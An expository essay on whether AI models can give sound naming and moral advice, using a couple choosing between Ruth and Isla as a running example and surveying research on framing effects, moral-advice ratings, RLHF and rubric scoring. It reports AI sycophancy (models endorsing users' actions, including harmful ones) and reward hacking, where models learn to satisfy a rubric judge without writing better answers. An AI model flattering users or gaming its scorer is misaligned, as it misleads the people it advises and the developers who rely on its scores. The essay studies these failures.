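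Most people also share some intuitions about how words sound. About 95% match the invented word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a pointed one. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight models that process speech and found that those with publicly available parameters did not match the sounds to the shapes as people do. A system that has only read about the effect could still describe it correctly, and that may be enough for it to warn parents that a name sounds harsh.

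In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closest to the parents' question by asking models to choose between pairs of common American names. Each of five models made 20,000 comparisons, covering 200 pairs in both orders with 50 versions of the question. In 65% to 75% of comparisons, the models chose the name that was more common among babies born in 2020. They tended to avoid names from 1960, and most favoured names that begin with a vowel.

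If these patterns extend to the parents' two names, the models would favour Isla before being given any information about the family, because Isla begins with a vowel and has been popular recently, while Ruth was most popular about a century ago. Blumer and colleagues did not ask people to choose between the same pairs. But many parents chose the names that were popular in 2020, so the models' preferences at least partly match those of the average parent.

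A more serious problem is that irrelevant details affect the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time. If its answers were otherwise stable, reversing the order would change its choice in at least 64% of pairs. (If it always took the first name in 64% of pairs and chose consistently in the other 36%, where its choice would come first half the time, the total would be 64 + 18 = 82.) The other four models depended much less on the order, but small changes to the question could alter their preferences too. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found that small models also favoured the first name, sometimes more strongly, when fitting names to sentences such as one about a 45th birthday. The odds of choosing the first name ranged from 2.5 to 1 to 22 to 1, depending on the model.

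When models invent names, they often reuse the same ones. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compared the names of characters in stories by 19 models with official birth records. In the French stories, 16.6% of named characters were called Leo, versus 0.7% of babies. A couple who asked such a model for an unusual baby name might get one that it had suggested to thousands of others.

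Human ratings of machine-made names are scarcer, and the closest example concerns labels for technical concepts. In *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026), two models made the same first choice of label for 16 of 28 concepts. Human judges either adopted these labels or firmly rejected them, so agreement between the models did not guarantee human approval.

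### What Ruth would express for these parents

A model with complete information about the name's general associations could identify Ruth as old, plain and biblical, but not what the name would express in this family, as the following additions to the story show.

| What the adviser learns | What choosing Ruth would probably express |
|---|---|
| Only the name | A liking for traditional names |
| Ruth was the father's mother, who died last year | His gratitude and grief |
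| At the wedding, she told the bride that her son could have done better | To the mother, that the insult does not matter |
| She later apologised, and the mother nursed her through her last illness | Perhaps a reconciliation that the mother had a part in |

The third fact makes the tribute hurtful, and the fourth may reverse that. A survey of opinions about the name Ruth would reveal neither fact. But once the adviser knows them, interpreting them takes mostly general knowledge, such as how long people remember an insult at a wedding and what an apology can repair. People have written a great deal about both, so a language model may be good at interpreting them.

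The adviser also has to notice when a fact is missing. An adviser who knew only the first two facts could give a fluent, sympathetic interpretation that would hurt the mother. A good adviser would ask her what she remembers about her mother-in-law before saying what the name would mean. The tests described above mostly supply all the facts at the start, so they do not measure whether models would ask for missing ones.

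### From stated values to unstated ones

Even someone who answers every question will mention only a few of the things they care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the difficulty of predicting the rest the "value generalisation problem". He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had an occasion to show it.

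He distinguishes this from the problem that the same behaviour can have several explanations. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Words can be just as ambiguous. If the mother writes, "Ruth could be a middle name," she may want to honour her mother-in-law a little or to end the discussion. Knowing what else she values and believes makes one explanation more likely. But the message will not cover everything she cares about, however well the adviser understands it.

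One solution is to rely on statistics, as Spotify does when it recommends a band that a listener has never heard. De Font-Reaulx thinks this fails for values that depend on highly personal circumstances and for events without precedent. His own solution starts from the observation that people value many things for what they lead to. For example, Miriam wants a vaccination because she does not want the flu. Someone who knows that she fears the flu and that she believes vaccination prevents it can predict that she will want the vaccination, even if she has never mentioned it.

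He expresses this in a formula. The value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x. If not getting x counts as zero, this simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = V(x) × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own, so they may rest on mistakes.

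Suppose the adviser thinks of using the maternal grandmother's name as a middle name, which the mother has never proposed. The mother has said she wants her family to have a place in the child's life, and the adviser gives this a value of 10. She thinks the middle name would raise the chance of this from 0.4 to 0.9, which adds 10 × 0.5 = 5. She also values peace with her husband at 8 and expects the suggestion to lower the chance of peace from 0.8 to 0.7, which subtracts 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. If she does not care about the middle name for its own sake, its total value is 4.2, and the adviser can predict that she would welcome it. But if a place for her family is worth only 1 to her, the total is −0.3, and she would rather not bring it up.

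The formula therefore works only if the adviser has roughly the right basic values. These are easy to get right with scorpions, since nearly everyone wants to avoid being stung. They are much harder to get right with a name, because the parents themselves may not know how much they value their families' recognition. Part of a name's value also lies in what it expresses rather than what it causes. The father may want to call his daughter Ruth out of gratitude even if nothing else comes of it. Adding "expressing gratitude" to the list of outcomes would require the adviser to judge whether this choice counts as gratitude, which raises the difficulty with thick concepts again.

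Values can depend on false beliefs, and De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help a man smoke if he does so because he thinks it is harmless. Similarly, the father might insist on the name Ruth because he believes his mother had hoped for it, when she had told her daughter-in-law that she disliked her own name. A system could correctly infer both what he wants now and what he would want if he knew this, but that would not settle which it should act on.

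His argument is philosophical and includes no experiment. Researchers could test the question directly by asking people to state some of their values, having a model predict their reactions to proposals they had never considered, and comparing its predictions with a close friend's. GPT-4o needed thousands of examples to learn the taste of the New Yorker's readers. No couple could supply that many, but a couple can tell an adviser immediately when a prediction about them is wrong.

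## How AI systems compare with people in moral and practical judgement

An adviser who understood the parents perfectly would still have to judge what they ought to do. For example, if only the mother knew that the late grandmother disliked being called Ruth, the adviser would have to decide whether she should tell her husband. Readers send dilemmas like this to The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, gives advice. Several groups of researchers have compared his replies with those of language models.

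### Ratings of machine advice

Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah and by GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but not significantly different in nuance. In another part of the research, raters preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people, though the differences were small. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

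GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage because it could have read Appiah's answers. Its training data overlaps in time with at least some of the columns, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. To avoid this problem, they used the older GPT-4 and 20 columns published after its release in March 2023. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model, so that raters would not simply be choosing between two styles.

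In their pilot study, some participants rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher on average than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48. The two were about equal, and any advantage for Appiah was probably no larger than a quarter of a point. Other participants saw both replies and chose the more useful one. The last column below converts the confidence intervals from the researchers' statistical model into percentages.

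| Who chose | Preferred GPT-4's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Ethics experts (academics and clergy) | 55.5% | 34–75% |

The experts' choices matter most, because lay readers may miss a subtle mistake. But only 11 experts made this choice, and their result could reflect a clear preference for either adviser.

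Most people say they do not want such advice from a machine. In Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, with 642 participants, those who saw only the dilemmas preferred ChatGPT to a human expert 27.4% of the time. The figure was 46.8% among those who read both replies and knew the sources, and 53.7% among those who read them without knowing the sources. Knowing the source lowered the preference for ChatGPT by about seven percentage points. The larger rise, from 27.4% to 46.8%, is harder to interpret because the question changed too. The first group said whose advice they would want, and the others said which reply was more useful.

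### What a preference shows

These ratings show that readers who have no part in a dilemma find a model's advice about as useful as a respected columnist's. They don't show that the advice is good, since nobody followed it and reported what happened. Readers may also have been responding to the writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults compare GPT-4's moral evaluations with ones written by undergraduates, without knowing the source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to style. Meincke and colleagues matched the style more closely, but they acknowledge that their participants also judged the substance and the writing together.

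In four of the 20 dilemmas, participants liked GPT-4's advice less once they had read it. Most of these dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether it is acceptable to move unattended beach gear. Appiah told the reader what to do, while GPT-4 stayed abstract. When a mother asks whether to tell her husband something, a sympathetic survey of both sides may please an onlooker more than it helps her.

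But the same doubts apply to Appiah. Most people who trust his column find his replies thoughtful and trust it for that reason, and few know how things turned out for the people who wrote to him. Anyone who considers finding his replies thoughtful a good reason to trust him has to give some weight to the same evidence about a machine.

### Tests with an answer key

Some tests of practical judgement do not rely on readers' preferences. Employers use situational-judgement tests, which describe a scene, often at work, and ask how suitable various responses would be. For example, a colleague might have taken credit for your idea in a meeting. The scoring key usually comes from experts' ratings. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center reported in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024) that models can do better than people on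 such a test.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The human figure comes from the tests' original validation studies, so people and models took the tests under different conditions, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which the researchers gave to people alongside the originals. Writing new versions would be difficult for a model that had only memorised the answers.

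Both results concern situations already described in words. EgoNormia, a 2025 benchmark, tested models on social norms in videos filmed from a participant's viewpoint, and the best models scored far below people. A naming consultant, who relies on voices and faces, works under conditions more like the video test.

Open dilemmas need a more detailed answer key. For MoReBench, another 2025 benchmark, philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each case, such as whether it considers everyone affected. Another model then checked which criteria each answer met. Leading models met only about 70% of the criteria, weighted by importance. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) objected that the benchmark compares different tasks, because the philosophers had listed everything that mattered while the models had written an ordinary answer. They asked the models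 to list criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered in 100 cases.

| Model | Covered by the model's list | Covered by its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Across 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 items that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

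This is good evidence that the original scores understated what models know about moral problems, but weaker evidence of judgement. Two small, old models covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, which suggests that writing such lists doesn't require good judgement. Strong and weak models differ much more clearly in their ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer. A list for the mother might include honesty, her husband's grief, the grandmother's privacy and the fact that the secret helps her side of the argument. She could probably have written most of it herself, and needs help deciding how much each point should count.

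### Answers that change with the wording

An adviser who weighs considerations well should reach the same conclusion however the client phrases the question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models often fail to do this. Their preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes a first study comparing models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. On other moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

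In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also report that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias the human participants did not have. Suppose such a model says no 70% of the time. If the mother asks, "Should I tell him?", it advises her to tell him in 30% of cases. If she asks, "Should I keep it to myself?", it advises her to tell him in 70% of cases, though her options are the same.

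In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that merely relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold. Another study, which Zhu and Lazar cite, found that adding irrelevant emotional context shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

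Models' answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the tram's path. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports putting each dilemma to two OpenAI models 1,000 times.

| Question and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
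|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever? GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Pull the lever? o1-mini | 99.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Push the man? GPT-4o | 0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Push the man? o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

If two people each asked GPT-4o about the lever, there is about a 25% chance (2 × 0.415 × 0.307) that one would hear yes and the other no. Two people who asked different friends might also hear opposite answers, but they would know they had asked different people. GPT-4o's users may think they are consulting a single adviser with a settled view.

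People's moral judgements also depend on presentation. They are less willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they have to push him themselves, and *A moral Turing test* found the same pattern in two GPT-3.5 models. This may not be a mistake, since many philosophers think that using a man's body to stop a tram is worse than diverting the tram. But that doesn't justify changing a judgement because "Case 1" has become "(A)". *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* notes that people also give contradictory judgements when morally irrelevant details of a description change. Overall, models seem to share some human framing effects, exaggerate others, and have a few of their own. Users can easily detect a model's inconsistency by reversing the question and asking again, which is harder to do with a person.

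### Siding with the person who asks

Two parents may each consult a chatbot alone after a quarrel. The mother might describe her husband as sentimental and stubborn, and he might describe her as cold. A good adviser would remember that each account gives only one side.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They excluded replies that took no clear position. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so 48% more often, which apparently means 48 percentage points more and would put them at about 87%.

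Their second set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The comparable human figure is 0%, but only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. Individual readers must sometimes have disagreed with it, and a close friend might have been kinder than strangers. Even so, an adviser who sides with half of the people a community has judged to be wrong is not very discerning. On a third set, of 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47%.

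The researchers then examined the effects on 2,405 people in three experiments. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either tended to agree with them or did not. Those who talked to the agreeable model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. All three compared agreeable replies with critical ones, so part of the difference may come from the critical replies making people more willing to apologise.

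Flattery from a person would probably do as much harm as flattery from an AI system. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a human and others that the same reply came from an AI system, and the effect on their judgement did not differ significantly. Wolff also found, in a dissertation, that advice from people and from AI had similar effects on participants who had already made a moral decision. But the models flattered more often than people did. Better training could change this, and Cheng and colleagues' figures do not cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

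Participants in their experiments also rated the flattering replies higher in quality, trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. The people who rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4o were judging advice to strangers, so flattery influenced them less. But developers who rely on their own users' ratings could make a model's judgement worse while its scores improve.

### When people disagree with one another

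The Reddit posts were useful because the forum had reached a verdict, but many questions have none. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models agreed with people when most people agreed with one another. When people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion, and they relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting the models to consider more values reduced the gap substantially.

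Ordinary scoring methods encourage this failure. Suppose 55% of people think the mother should tell her husband and 45% think she should not. A model that always answers that she should tell him will agree with a randomly chosen person 55% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as people do will agree only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). Always giving the majority answer therefore scores higher, but it hides the disagreement. A good adviser would tell the mother that sensible people differ about this and explain why.

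Some models also exaggerate preferences that people have only weakly. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* puts the preference for sparing those who obey the law at 0.4 for people and 0.8 for most models in the GPT-4o family. When one group is crossing legally and the other is not, these figures correspond to sparing the law-abiding group 70% and 90% of the time. The models also had a stronger preference for saving humans over pets (0.9 against 0.6), but a weaker preference based on age (0.2 against 0.5).

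An average over humanity would be a poor guide for any particular family. Many Ashkenazi Jewish families name children after dead relatives and avoid the names of living ones, while many Sephardic families name children after living grandparents to honour them. An adviser who knew only the Ashkenazi custom might alarm a Sephardic grandmother called Ruth by telling her that a baby given her name would be named after a dead relative. If the adviser knew only the Sephardic custom, they might not realise that an Ashkenazi father had chosen a name in mourning.

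### Testing competence instead of performance

A model could give acceptable advice in all of these tests for bad reasons. In a 2026 Nature paper, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed a way to detect this. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. One co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026) that calling models moral experts "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

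*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack moral competence under a stronger definition, which requires motives and concern for others. Haas and colleagues' definition requires neither, and researchers can test whether a model meets it by changing the features of a case.

Researchers describe three obstacles to testing moral reasoning in AI models. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a model may be reproducing moral reasoning from its training data instead of working through the case. Training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so examiners need cases that are unfamiliar or that misleadingly resemble familiar ones. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who is also the child's half-brother. A model that matched this case to discussions of incest might condemn it without noticing that no incest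 took place.

Another obstacle, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations interact in a single case. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues want tests that vary both kinds of detail. For the mother's dilemma, examiners could add a relevant detail, such as the grandmother having made her promise to keep the secret, or an irrelevant one, such as the two women having been in the kitchen at the time. Suppose one model changes its advice after 70% of the relevant changes and 10% of the irrelevant ones, while another changes it after 70% and 60%. The two would score equally on a test with only relevant changes, even though the second responds far more often to details that should not matter.

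Someone has to decide which details are relevant, and even a usually irrelevant one, such as the day of the week, would matter if Monday were the anniversary of the grandmother's death. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a bootstrapping problem in using a language model to make these decisions, because the examiner's own competence is in doubt. The paper avoids marking each answer right or wrong by checking only whether a model keeps identifying the same moral features when irrelevant details change. This test can reveal incompetence, but passing it doesn't establish competence, because a model that identified the same wrong features every time would do perfectly.

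The last obstacle is pluralism. Standards differ between cultures and between fields such as medicine and the law, and a model may answer from several incompatible standpoints without settling on one. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop separate tests for different cultures. Such tests would help with naming customs, but less with the parents, who disagree even though they belong to the same culture.

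May thinks that current AI systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it. The available evidence does not clearly support the first claim. Irrelevant features, such as the label "(A)", influence some of these systems' answers, but irrelevant features also influence people, and we do not usually conclude that people have no moral competence. It seems better to treat competence as a matter of degree and ask how often an adviser's answers depend on the relevant features.

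### Knowing what one does not know

Moral tests, like tests of implied meaning, seldom check whether a model notices that a fact is missing. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) test this among other abilities in *Discerning What Matters*, and complain that the usual cases already highlight the moral features. Before answering the mother, an adviser should probably ask how sure she is that the grandmother disliked the name, and whether it was a lasting feeling or a passing remark.

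Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) treat abilities of this kind as central to wisdom in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They think people need wisdom for problems that no calculation can solve, for instance because the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the decision will change what the person wants. Naming a child arguably has all three features.

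On their account, people handle such problems with two sorts of strategy. Some deal with the problem directly, such as the rule of thumb "put family relationships first" or a story about how things might turn out. Others, which they call metacognitive, manage the first sort, for example by noticing that information is missing, choosing between conflicting rules, or checking whether a plan is producing an absurd result. In the mother's case, "be honest with your husband" conflicts with "don't hurt someone who is grieving". A wise adviser would look beyond the first rule that came to mind. She might find out whether the husband is about to announce the name to his relatives, since the truth would be harder to hear after that.

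Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition. They cite evidence that models invent answers instead of stating that they lack the information, and misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. The preprint was last revised in May 2025, so these findings describe models that companies have since replaced. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 made a similar mistake when they concluded from a few failed attempts that a research problem was impossible.

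Johnson and colleagues propose starting tests of machine wisdom from tasks that psychologists already use with people. A participant reads about a social dilemma and reflects aloud on what should happen next, and raters score the reflection on criteria fixed in advance, such as whether it considers other points of view. Models would get new, more detailed versions of these tasks, and some should concern the model's own conduct, such as whether to carry out a request that may be unethical. Raters would assess the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Johnson and colleagues add that no such test can replace experience of a system in the real world, and that it should therefore be introduced slowly.

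Raters would need to be careful, because a model could learn to imitate humility by ending every answer with a remark that it may be missing something. Examiners could counter this by mixing cases that lack a crucial fact with complete cases. A model that always asked for more information would then pass all the incomplete cases but fail the rest.

They could also have the model state how confident it is in predictions that the family can check. Suppose it predicts how people in the mother's position will react to its suggestions, and is right 60% of the time. Each prediction's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. If the model always states 90% confidence, its average score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it always states 60%, the average is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The model is right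 equally often in both cases, but the second score is better because its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

An adviser can know these limits and still have bad aims, as a skilled swindler does. Johnson and colleagues reply that people with good metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and they hope the same will be true of machines. This inference is uncertain, because the two may go together in people for reasons of upbringing or temperament that do not apply to machines. A model might identify what information it lacks about the grandmother's secret, put the right questions to the mother, and then give her whatever answer would keep her talking.

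## How judgement is trained and scored when there is no correct answer

A model that gives the mother whatever answer keeps her talking may have learned what its training rewarded. Developers can reward correct answers when a program can check them, as with a proof written in Lean. No program can check whether Isla is a better name than Ruth, so developers usually rely on people's preferences instead.

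### From preferences to scores

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that it emerged mainly as a way to train systems for goals that are hard to specify. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

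Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

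Suppose 60% of raters think Isla is a better name than Ruth. The formula then gives e<sup>r<sub>Isla</sub> − r<sub>Ruth</sub></sup> = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the difference in scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The same figure could describe a population in which everyone has a firm opinion and 60% favour Isla, or one in which everyone is undecided and leans slightly towards Isla. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats each recorded choice as a sample from a population's preferences. This is a reasonable way to estimate how the population divides, but the score no longer shows who preferred which name.

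Some patterns of preference do not fit any set of scores. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three names from best to worst. The first group ranks them Ruth, Isla, Eleanor; the second, Isla, Eleanor, Ruth; and the third, Eleanor, Ruth, Isla. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer Ruth to Isla, two-thirds prefer Isla to Eleanor, and two-thirds prefer Eleanor to Ruth. The formula's best fit gives all three names the same score and so predicts an even split for each pair.

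### What happens to the minority

A system that only maximises the score will pick Isla every time, and the 40% who preferred Ruth will have no influence on its answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the same would happen if raters split 51 to 49, even if the reward model measured the split perfectly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse.

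Developers therefore add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting distribution, which means the probabilities it gave to different answers before this stage of training. The system now maximises

average score − β × KL(new distribution, starting distribution)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Developers choose β, the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e<sup>r/β</sup>. If Isla and Ruth are the only options, this means

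odds of Isla after training = odds before training × 1.5<sup>1/β</sup>

The table gives the probability that the trained system picks Isla.

| Probability of Isla before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

The system reproduces the raters' split only when the penalty's strength, β, is 1 and the model initially had no preference. A weaker penalty lets the majority's preference dominate, and a stronger one mostly preserves the model's initial preferences. Models are seldom neutral at the start. When Xiao and colleagues had the language model Llama-2-7B write pairs of answers, it usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each additional word makes a text less probable.

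Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over more answers, which in theory makes the trained model match the raters' split. In their experiments on two models that are small by current standards, a measure of the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

Matching the split would still be a strange aim for an adviser. A system that recommended Isla to a random 60% of couples and Ruth to the rest would reproduce the raters' split without helping anyone. The couples who would be happy with Ruth have their own reasons, and an adviser has to find out which couples they are.

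### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can reduce their dependence on raters by writing down what they want. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method in which an AI system judges answers by a short list of principles, called a "constitution", and its judgements replace people's labels of which answers are harmful. People still have to choose the principles. The paper argues that developers of a general system cannot avoid such a choice, though they can leave it hidden or implicit.

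They also have to decide how much the principles should settle. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) compared principles aimed at particular bad traits with a constitution that asked only for what is "best for humanity". The general version discouraged the traits almost as well but, as the paper acknowledges, it leaves important moral questions to a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A principle such as "respect both parents' families" would have the same drawback in the parents' case. Respect is a thick concept, so the AI system would have to decide whether calling the baby Ruth respects the mother's family or slights it.

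Rubrics are more specific. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular question, each with a weight, and a judge, usually another language model, checks which of them an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that training on checkable answers is a special case, in which the rubric has a single criterion, namely whether the answer is correct. A rubric for the mother's question might look like this:

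| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks what she remembers about her mother-in-law | 3 |
| Considers what the name would mean to her own family | 2 |
| Mentions that Ruth is an old-fashioned name | 1 |

An answer that meets the first and last criteria would score 4 out of 6. Such scores give developers a training signal for questions that have no correct answer, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes systems that compile the criteria automatically from web pages. But a person, or a model trained on people's judgements, has to assign three points to asking about the mother-in-law. The judge then has to decide whether a passing reference to the mother's family counts as considering it. Experts find such lists hard to write, as Zhu and Lazar discovered when they checked the philosophers' criteria for moral dilemmas.

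Principles and rubrics therefore change which human judgements a system needs. Raters can judge a finished answer without explaining their judgement, but a rubric writer has to know beforehand what a good answer would contain. That is easy for the facts about a name but much harder for the remark at the wedding, which nobody would think to include before the mother had mentioned it.

### Why a measure loses value when systems train on it

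Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", meaning a stand-in for what people actually want. A stand-in can work well for comparing answers that nobody wrote to please it and badly for training a system. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as an equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

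The scorer's bias includes a preference for long answers, flattery and self-praise. Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus this bias, with no random error. If quality and bias vary independently and by the same amount across a model's drafts, each following a bell curve, then on average half of the top-scoring draft's lead over the average draft comes from bias. The other half comes from quality, so choosing that draft is still an improvement.

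Quality starts to fall when it conflicts with what the judge likes. For example, a mother may need to hear that she is tempted to reveal the grandmother's secret because it would win her an argument. If saying so earns the answer 1 point for quality but loses it 2 points because the judge likes flattery, training will teach the model to leave it out. Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to models that flattered them, which suggests that human raters have this bias too.

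Training a model to score ever higher with one reward model eventually lowers its score with a more reliable one, according to earlier research that *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific rubrics and had both the training judge and a stronger judge grade their answers throughout. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the models never had a fixed target, raised the stronger judge's scores modestly, by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

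Any fixed test of judgement loses value in the same way once developers train models on it.

### How alike models' answers are

If training favours the majority's choice, models should give similar answers even to questions that have many possible answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research that traces part of this sameness to raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. For the largest study of it, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots, including requests for stories, slogans and advice on learning a skill.

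For 100 of these queries, they generated 50 answers from each of more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25. They measured similarity with software that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so texts with much the same content score close to 1. Answers by the same model to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers by different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

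These figures are less alarming than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same query only with answers to unrelated queries, which naturally have little in common. Two answers to the same query typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Some sameness remains after this correction, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

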